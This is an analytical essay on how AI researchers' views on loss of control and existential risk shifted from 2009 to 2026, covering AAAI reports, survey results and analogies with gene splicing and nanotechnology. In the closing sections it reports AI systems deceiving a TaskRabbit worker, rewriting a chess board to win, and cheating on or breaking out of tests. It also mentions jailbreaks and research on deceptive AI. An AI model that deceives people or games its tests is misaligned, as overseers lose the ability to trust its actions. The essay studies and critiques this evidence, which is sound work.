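Both reports recommend work on verification, but Conitzer and Russell are less confident about it. They ask whether formal proof that a system is safe might be "hopeless in the age of neural networks". Much of their advice consists of such questions. They ask whether developers should build safety in from the start, test for it before release, or monitor systems afterwards, and whether an ethics board should review a plan to train a model on the whole web. They also ask what the early signs would be that AI systems were escaping human control. By asking this last question, they treat loss of control as a normal research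 problem. They propose no limit on building more capable machines, although Russell signed a statement calling for one that October.

They also object to the idea that ethics researchers deal with present harms and safety researchers with future ones. They point out that a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a present safety problem, and that building an AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. They note that both groups campaigned against autonomous weapons, and they welcome the new association for safe and ethical AI.

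### Hype and general intelligence

Other parts of the 2025 report are closer to the mood of 2009. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) argues that AI has repeatedly gone through bubbles of hype since 1956, and that most people are first encountering it in the latest one, without the means to judge what they hear. For example, social scientists studied how to help truck drivers who would lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive when predicted. Brooks borrows a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that talking about "AI" in general is like having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines.

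Brooks writes that people who have worked in AI for decades see many public statements by "people quite new to the field" as out of line with reality, and he asks how the veterans can get back into the conversation. His examples are mostly of excessive optimism, and he mentions loss of control only when he cites a 2017 study that found public concern about it was growing. He does not aim his criticism at the best-known warnings, and it would be a weak objection to them, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all worked in the field for decades.

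The chapter also raises the idea of a public collection of AI predictions that researchers would check regularly. This would hold promises, warnings and reassurances to the same standard, which would make boundary-work harder. The 2009 panel's reassurance could not have gone into the collection as it stood, because it gave no date.

AAAI's chapter on artificial general intelligence, to which Bengio and Peter Norvig contributed, is sceptical in another way. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent of the researchers AAAI surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. In 2009, the panel offered reassurance about control because it doubted the pace of progress. The 2025 report includes such doubts alongside the argument that people might lose control. These positions are compatible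 because researchers could reach general intelligence by another method, and a slow arrival would not make objectives easier to state.

Doubts about scaling are also convenient for many academics. In a submission to the US government, AAAI (2025) wrote that language models had exposed technical limitations, and that public money should therefore support many different approaches. Its example was neural networks, which researchers had once underrated. If larger language models were enough, companies could do the remaining work, and there would be less reason to fund university research on other methods. AAAI's members therefore have an interest in the claim, though that does not make it wrong.

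The term "artificial general intelligence" has become acceptable. In 2009 its enthusiasts held a small conference of their own. In December 2025, AAAI panel members began a series of video discussions about their report, and general intelligence was the first topic.

### The alignment tracks

The 2023 presidents' letter encouraged conferences to add tracks on responsibility and ethics. AAAI went further for its 2025 conference by introducing a special track on AI alignment, replacing an earlier one on "safe, robust and responsible AI". A special track ranks well above a workshop because it has its own chairs and criteria, and its papers appear in the main proceedings.

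AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* lists eight topics. Most of them, such as scalable oversight, robustness, governance and the participation of affected communities, are familiar from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or from AI ethics. One topic, "Superintelligence", covers how to control systems that may surpass human intelligence "in some respects". Chess programs already surpass humans in one respect, so even a sceptic could work under this heading. The organisers said they wanted to put such problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Their call refers to "risks" but does not mention catastrophe or extinction.

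Authors submitting to the track also had to choose keywords for their papers. One option was "Corribility and Controllability", evidently a misspelling of "corrigibility", the subject of the paper that Yudkowsky and his co-authors had presented at an AAAI workshop ten years earlier, in 2015. AAAI (2025) repeated the misspelling in an almost identical call for the 2026 conference.

The alignment track is small but growing. In 2025 its papers filled 586 pages, one of the 28 issues of the proceedings, according to AAAI (2025). In 2026 they filled 979 pages. The proceedings are numbered continuously and the alignment papers end on page 38,182, so they make up at most 2.6 per cent of the pages. That is close to the Georgetown observatory's estimate that safety accounted for about 2 per cent of AI research in earlier years. The figure excludes any safety papers in the main track, which received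 nearly 29,000 submissions, according to AAAI (2026).

dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an online bibliography, lists 106 papers in the second year's alignment track. None has "superintelligence", "extinction" or "catastrophe" in its title. On a generous reading, about nine titles concern problems that people worried about long-term risk made prominent:

- Three are about supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors. Two of these mention scalable oversight, and the third is on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model trains a stronger one.
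- Four are about agents that deceive, seek power or end up with the wrong goals. One is called "Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends".
- One is about theoretical limits on aligning AI with people.
- One is about detecting developers who split up a large training run to avoid regulation.

Far more papers are about getting chatbots to follow people's preferences, or about "jailbreaks", tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Some seem to have little to do with alignment in any sense, including papers on melanoma diagnosis, colour perception and how well language models write Chinese essays. A few of these may fit the call's broad topics, such as interpretability. Others look like the relabelling that Open Philanthropy had worried about.

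Titles are a rough guide, since technical wording can hide an author's motives. Still, the track shows that researchers with different concerns now share a venue for "alignment" work as well as the word itself. Seth Lazar, who signed the FAccT statement as a member of its executive committee, co-wrote a paper on whether language models reason well about morality. Aylin Caliskan, another signatory, co-wrote one on bias against 93 stigmatised groups. Their papers appeared in the same issue as work on deception and oversight, so the track meets Star's stricter standard for a boundary object better than most uses of "AI safety" do.

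The large machine learning conferences accept safety work under broader categories. NeurIPS's 2024 call listed safety with fairness and privacy under the social and economic aspects of machine learning. The International Conference on Machine Learning had a heading that year for "trustworthy" machine learning, and the International Conference on Learning Representations combined alignment, safety, fairness and privacy in one area for 2025. These categories support Rossi's statement in AAAI's report that ethics and safety had become central themes at all the major conferences, if "central" means that each has a regular place for them. Unlike AAAI's track, none of the three headings specifically mentions the control of systems more capable than people.

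### Which signs of absorption are present

Venues and careers are the clearest of the five signs. A researcher can now publish on scalable oversight in the proceedings of the field's main society and list it like any other paper. Two of the five chairs of the 2025 alignment track worked at Anthropic, but all three chairs in 2026 were at universities, two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one at Colorado State University. One of the three, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had been a doctoral student of Russell's, and working on alignment evidently did not prevent him from having an academic career.

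Vocabulary has changed unevenly. AAAI lists "superintelligence" as a keyword, but none of the 106 papers has the word in its title. Researchers may have thought it would put reviewers off, or their work may have been about something else.

Official statements are weaker evidence of what a society accepts than they seem. In 2023, the presidents added a note that they were not speaking for their institutions, and the 2025 report describes its findings as the opinions of the panel's members. AAAI has thus published, but not adopted, the argument that people might lose control of AI. In 2009 it published the opposite view, also as the findings of a panel.

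Money is the weakest of the five. AAAI can publish work on a subject and lend it prestige, but it does not pay for the research, and most of the known funding for work on extreme risks still comes from a few donors and AI companies.

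## What surveys show that AI researchers believe

A few dozen senior people wrote AAAI's 2009 and 2025 reports, and ordinary researchers may not have changed their minds along with them. Surveys are the best way to find out, although the results depend heavily on who replies and on the wording of the questions.

### Early surveys and the AI Impacts series

The surveys whose forecasts Etzioni attacked in 2016 also covered the dangers of AI. In 2012 and 2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups what long-run effect they expected from machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied. On average, they gave an 18 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. The average was 24 per cent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence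 and 8 per cent among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, avoided mixing such different groups by surveying people who had published at particular conferences. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning. In 2022 it contacted half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which in October 2023 went to nearly everyone who had published in the previous year in any of six leading conferences and journals.

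All three surveys included a question about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming that such machines would one day exist, respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
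| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Respondents who want society to give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, researchers' expected date moved 13 years closer. Hinton and Bengio also shortened their forecasts in spring 2023. Yet the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

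Support for safety research grew mostly between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, so those warnings can't explain it. The growth coincided with the years when senior researchers vouched for the subject and others turned it into machine learning problems. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly. Its examples included research on making algorithms easier to interpret, on maximising AI's public benefits, and on long-term existential risk.

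The share of respondents who called Russell's problem of badly stated objectives very important, or among the most important in the field, also rose from about 40 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023. Most respondents still did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

Conference authors were much less sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the 2009 panel had been. In all three surveys, AI Impacts described an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent each time gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. This claim is milder than Good's because it concerns the pace of technology, not whether people keep control of it. The median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people within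 two years of matching them.

In a 2023 survey, 82 per cent of AI researchers thought it likely that by 2043 some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Seeking power was the only one of the survey's eleven traits that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Researchers were thus more ready to expect something like reward hacking than the power-seeking Omohundro had predicted.

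### Asking for one worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020, and analysed 4,260 surveys. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3 per cent named existential risk. They more often named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or jobs (7.1).

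The ranking depends partly on how the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment were each counted separately from existential risk. Together, the five categories come to 12 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one of them. That is more than any single category. But merging categories also enlarges other worries. Nearly a quarter of the answers, for example, mentioned some kind of malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

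Most respondents were positive about AI, and only 9 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. About half thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### How one researcher can give both answers

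A researcher who works on image recognition might be practically certain that AI will spread misinformation, because it already does, and also think there is a 1 in 20 chance that far more capable AI will one day wipe out humanity. She would answer "5 per cent" if AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, and "misinformation" if the UCL team asked what worries her most.

Suppose that 97 out of 100 researchers give extinction a 5 per cent chance but worry more about other risks, while the remaining three worry most about extinction and give it a 50 per cent chance. Surveying the same hundred people, AI Impacts would accurately report a median estimate of 5 per cent, and the UCL team would accurately report that 3 per cent of researchers worry most about existential risk.

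In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86 per cent of the respondents who rated eleven troubling scenarios thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

The answers are compatible, but they raise doubt about how firmly the imaginary researcher believes in her 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who ranked dangers by expected harm would put extinction far ahead of misinformation. She may have good reasons for ranking them differently, perhaps because misinformation is already doing harm and she has some idea how to reduce it. Or she may use "5 per cent" to mean only that extinction is unlikely but she can't rule it out.

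### How much the wording matters

Some of the evidence supports that second reading. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risks from AI, after showing some of them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Those who saw the examples gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that someone who means one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. Her argument deals with rounding, but it doesn't show that people have a settled number in mind before being asked.

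In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5 per cent. When the question named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was higher, at 10 per cent, as it had been in 2022. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction by any route. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

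Forecasts of dates varied even more with the wording of the question. Respondents who gave a year for a set probability put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a set year put it 34 years away. The 2047 forecast combines both sets of answers. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

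A question about plausibility gave a different result. In 2022, 36 per cent of the language technology researchers surveyed agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war (Felton, 2022, *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*). Respondents could agree whether they put the chance at 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

### What researchers know about the argument

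*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked at how well experts know the case for long-term risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 (10 per cent) replied. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth of respondents therefore agreed with both statements. Dietterich and Horvitz had taken much the same position in 2015.

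Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that can't be right if 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, as the detailed results imply. On either figure, many researchers who give a probability of extinction are probably doing so without knowing the main argument for expecting it.

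The respondents who knew least about basic AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain these concepts better. That may help, but the link could also exist because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme for people entering that field. Including them would strengthen the link between knowledge and worry, whatever its cause.

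AAAI surveyed its own community for its 2025 report and received 475 replies, about two thirds of them from academics and a fifth from students. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, while 36 per cent, or about 170 people, chose public perceptions of AI. The finding that 76 per cent doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence therefore mainly reflects the views of members who wanted to discuss general intelligence. Field found similar doubt in a smaller sample, however, where only 27 per cent thought existing machine learning methods could produce it.

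Researchers can doubt that larger models will be enough to achieve general intelligence and still think them worth building. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* overlooked this when it took AAAI's results to mean that the field is pursuing general intelligence the wrong way. AAAI also found that 77 per cent of respondents prioritised designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing general intelligence directly. This shows some caution, but the wording favoured that answer because few people would choose an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits.

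About 60 per cent of those who answered on AI agents saw a problem of "misalignment", by which AAAI meant a poor fit between a language model's general knowledge and the needs of a particular system. Counting uses of the word would therefore overstate concern about loss of control.

### Who answers and who pays

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other donors connected with effective altruism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers suggested that the 2023 survey reflected those donors' concerns. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey did not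 specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out FAccT and the other main ethics conference.

Dietterich's objection applies to the question with five outcomes. It is weaker against the three extinction questions, which did not require that assumption and still had medians of 5 or 10 per cent. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because the only extinction question that specified a cause received a higher estimate.

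Grace responds to the funding criticism in the FAQ by saying that the group spent about $100,000 paying respondents $50 each so that people without strong opinions would take part, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased sample. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. These respondents are very unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of extinction.

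A self-selected audience gave very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked attendees a nearly identical question, and that the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent.

Sceptics who refuse to take part, as Dietterich did, could bias the results the other way. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps a tenth of the people who didn't respond had avoided the survey because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who replied, the true median would be about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether the other non-respondents would have answered that way.

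On the question with five outcomes, about 1,560 published AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad result. In 2016 critics could suggest that only outsiders took the possibility seriously. These replies rule that out, even if every researcher who did not reply thought the danger negligible.

About 5 per cent of those invited finished the UCL survey, compared with 14 per cent for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL survey's response rate as 7.6 per cent, which includes everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent, which includes only the 4,260 people in the final analysis. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

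### Surveys as boundary-work

Both sides cite these results as evidence of what the field thinks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to the race towards superintelligence and refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 38 per cent of respondents in 2023 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. However, that question did not mention misalignment, and the other 62 per cent gave a lower chance. In addition, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

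Karanam, a member of the UCL team, makes the opposite mistake. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers that the survey "suggests not" and calls the 3 per cent figure "a clear corrective to the media hype". But the survey asked only for people's greatest worry, so the figure doesn't show how many were worried about existential risk at all. Karanam does acknowledge that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche ideology into the mainstream, which fits the history of mainstream research absorbing these concerns.

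The two groups also disagree about what researchers are experts in. AI Impacts treats researchers as well placed to make educated guesses about AI's future, though it warns that the guesses are unreliable. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for forecasts hides the uncertainty and variety of scientific opinion, and they prefer to ask researchers about their own field. Gieryn would see both as selective descriptions of scientists, each suited to a different conclusion. The choice of question affects the results more than either group's choice of sample. Asking everyone about extinction gets an estimate from everyone, whereas letting respondents choose only one worry divides the answers so that each worry has a small share.

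### Opinion since 2023

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the FAQ lists its results as still to come. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that the UCL answers also date from 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Progress has since overtaken some forecasts, such as the 2023 estimate that AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

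More recent studies mostly draw on wider groups of experts. In late 2025 a panel of 272 specialists judged that 18 of 24 risks were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months a panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters had raised its expectations of AI's impact.

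A recent survey is one sign of a larger change among researchers themselves. In 2023 they were divided over speed: 35 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38 per cent said faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, since a person may want the leading companies to slow down while welcoming progress elsewhere. But on this evidence, the leaders who called for a pause in 2023 may now have the majority of the field behind them that they lacked then.

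## Did boundary-work or evidence change the field's judgement?

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public about loss of control. By November 2026 more than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Researchers may have changed their minds because of the evidence. They may have followed their professional interests, as Gieryn's theory would predict. Or organised advocates backed by donors may have won the field over.

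Each explanation implies a different timing. If researchers followed evidence, their opinions should have changed soon after AI systems gained new abilities, or after someone saw the systems misbehave as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. If they followed their own interests, the change should have come when money or prestige became available, or when outsiders threatened their freedom to do research. If advocates persuaded them, the change should have come after the conferences, letters and grants, and mostly among the people these reached.

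All three explanations can be partly true. Gieryn, following the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, held that an ideology can both smooth over contradictions in people's work and advance their interests. It is therefore more useful to ask what each one explains that the others cannot.

### Three turning points

| Turning point | Evidence | Interests | Organised advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: AAAI's panel plays down loss of control | Fits: progress was slow | Fits: alarm threatened the field's image and freedom | Fits: advocates had little money and few academic posts |
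| 2014–2016: some senior researchers endorse safety work, others dismiss it | Partly fits: deep learning was succeeding, but the predicted misbehaviour had hardly appeared | Partly fits: explains some dismissals, but the grants came after the endorsements | Fits: a book and a conference came just before the open letter |
| 2022–2023: leading scientists warn of extinction | Fits: ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just appeared | Fits company leaders better than Hinton and Bengio | Partly fits: advocates organised the statements, but had made the same arguments for years |

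The events of 2009 fit every explanation, so the content of the panel's report is better evidence than their timing. The report proposed reassuring the public without giving a date, and it left out McAllester's dissent and the scientists who had raised the danger. Slow progress was a good reason to think that dangerous machines were far off, but it didn't justify these choices. A wish to protect the field's reputation explains them better, although a hurried summary of a committee's discussions might look much the same.

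Selman attributed the change of mood by 2015 to machines beginning to see and hear, which suggests that evidence changed the field's judgement. But Andrew Ng knew the progress in deep learning as well as anyone and still dismissed the danger. Working for a company that sold AI does not alone explain his view, since Demis Hassabis did too and took the danger seriously. Evidence of misbehaviour came too late to explain the open letter of January 2015, since OpenAI did not describe its circling racing boat until December 2016. Musk promised his money after the letter, partly because of who had signed it, so that cannot explain the letter either. The advocates were active at the right time. They gave Russell an audience and some allies, but they did not convert him, since he had already asked in his 1994 textbook what would happen if AI succeeded.

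Self-interest does not easily explain Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, because those warnings cast doubt on the value of their own life's work. LeCun saw the same language models and was not alarmed. He had a commercial interest in his view, both at Meta and in his own company, so it is unclear whether that view came from self-interest or from his judgement of the evidence.

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers forecast earlier dates after ChatGPT, but their support for safety research had mostly grown before it, and the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones. Still, new AI abilities seem to have changed researchers' forecast dates, and field-building seems to have changed what they thought worth studying. Neither had much effect on how dangerous they thought AI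 was.

Interests explain how people expressed these changes better than they explain the changes themselves. For example, they help explain why company leaders signed warnings that didn't commit them to anything. Evidence also can't explain why the field's treatment of Omohundro's argument changed. The panel's report passed over the argument in 2009, and Russell and his co-authors took it up in 2015, but nobody had tested it in between. The field had changed its view of which arguments were worth considering, and boundary-work describes that change better than evidence does.

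### Gene splicing and nanotechnology

Two other fields have had to judge the risk of a catastrophe that nobody had seen. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists, including pioneers of the method, published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

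About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years, as the feared harm did not appear. The biologists also protected their autonomy. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and the scientists' own rules helped prevent legislation.

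The opposite happened in nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. He promised enormous wealth but warned that self-copying machines might spread and consume the living world, a scenario called "gray goo". The book made nanotechnology famous. But when the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, most of the money went to very small-scale chemistry, materials and electronics, which had little to do with Drexler's machines.

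Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had campaigned for the programme, argued in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He wrote that a device that placed atoms one by one would need several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules without them. Their exchange appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 and ended with Smalley telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children".

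That same week President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House of Representatives had voted for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but in the final law Congress instead requested a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practised. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing might achieve, and recommended experiments. Nobody has built Drexler's machines since. He may have been wrong about what was possible, but the programme's leaders had a budget to protect and pushed him out well before anyone had settled the question.

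Neither danger had been proven, so lack of proof cannot explain why biologists acted and nanotechnologists did not. Berg and his colleagues ran the laboratories in question and could stop the experiments. Drexler had a doctorate in his subject but worked mostly outside university chemistry, and he was warning about machines that might be decades away. Selman made a similar comparison when he said that AI could not simply copy the biologists, because their experiments put researchers and the public at immediate risk.

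AI in 2009 was much like nanotechnology, with outsiders describing distant machines to a field that had a reputation to protect. By 2023 it was closer to biology, since some of the people raising the alarm had invented the methods. Advocates for AI safety also had wealthy donors who could pay for university posts, whereas Drexler's supporters had nothing on that scale. But AI still lacked anything like the biologists' weakened bacteria, and the companies that would have to stop were competing with each other. (Drexler himself later worked on AI at Bostrom's institute.)

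### Four tests for a danger nobody has seen

AI researchers have judged long-term risk by asking who was warning about it, how soon it might happen, whether anyone could run an experiment on it, and whether anyone had demonstrated it. These are sensible questions, but some of the answers have little to do with whether a claim is true.

A speaker's standing is useful evidence when listeners can't judge the argument themselves, especially on matters the speaker knows first-hand, such as what current systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain why trusting people with a good forecasting record doesn't work for very rare events in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

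They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, so G reports a one-in-a-million event as one in a hundred, which is ten thousand times too high. If G's floor is ε and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, and their scores on those events differ only slightly. F's average lead is therefore of order ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Chance variation in the scores hides a lead this small unless there are around 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic rule or 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts or a trillion. Someone could therefore predict elections very well and greatly exaggerate the risk of extinction without their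 record showing it.

The expected date of a danger helps people set priorities, since it is reasonable to deal with urgent problems first, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. AI researchers have also predicted dates poorly. Simon's 1965 forecast was decades too early, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to prove important theorems much later than it did.

A request for an experiment can be both fair and boundary-work. Gieryn describes how British governments in the 1860s and 1870s asked the Church of England to call days of national prayer against cattle plague and cholera. In 1872 John Tyndall encouraged a proposal to make one hospital the focus of the nation's prayers and compare its death rate before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal turned the dispute into one for scientists to judge. Much the same happened when AI researchers recast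 the problem of badly stated goals as reward hacking, which they could measure. They learned a good deal from this, but how easily a problem can be studied is a poor measure of its danger, because a small hazard may be easy to measure and a large one may be impossible to test safely.

Demonstration is the best of these tests for harms that people can survive and learn from. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. But nobody could use the lesson after a permanent loss of control over AI, so anyone who insists on seeing the whole harm first will act too late. Yet if frightening enough scenarios need no demonstration, people will have to take scenarios such as gray goo, and every other equally frightening one, seriously.

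### How much evidence a permanent harm requires

Part of the difficulty comes from confusing how likely a harm is with how likely it must be to justify a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth its cost if p is greater than C/L. Evidence should determine p, and a larger loss only lowers the threshold C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, the precaution is worthwhile when p is greater than one in a thousand.

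In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reject the proposal that researchers should accept any kind of data as evidence of dangerous AI behaviour because the consequences could be catastrophic. They argue that judging evidence by the importance of the outcome leads to groupthink. They are right that the stakes should not affect how researchers estimate the probability of danger. But people can estimate that probability strictly and still act when it is low, as they do when they leave a building because of an alarm that is usually false.

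The formula is also easy to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, because it prevents all future lives, then almost any probability of it justifies almost any measure to prevent it. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. When L is that large, the result depends on a value of p that nobody can check.

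A better estimate would require the kind of knowledge astronomers have about asteroids. They have never seen an impact that ended a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Some AI agents have cheated on tests or broken out of them, but nobody knows of a law that relates the number of these small failures to the chance of a catastrophic one, so counting them can't yet produce a probability of extinction.

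Until there is such a law, people can at least examine each step of a warning separately and ask for evidence for the steps that can be tested. The gray goo warning does badly by this standard because nobody has built even a simple version of Drexler's assembler. The argument about AI does better, since researchers can measure how capable machines are and how often they pursue goals their makers did not intend. The biologists' moratorium is also a useful model for taking precautions. It covered named experiments, and scientists could lift it as they learned more, so it would have done fairly little harm if the fear had proved groundless.

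### Critics of the current evidence

Some of the most useful criticism now comes from people who take the risk seriously. Summerfield and colleagues, for example, all worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. They compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised chimpanzees like her almost as their children collected impressive examples and seldom counted the rest. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same result from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded the sessions and analysed them statistically. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request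 for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 became famous for its claim that the model had deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who repeated the story seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. In a study of AI systems playing chess, one model tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. That result is convincing, but the experimenters defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

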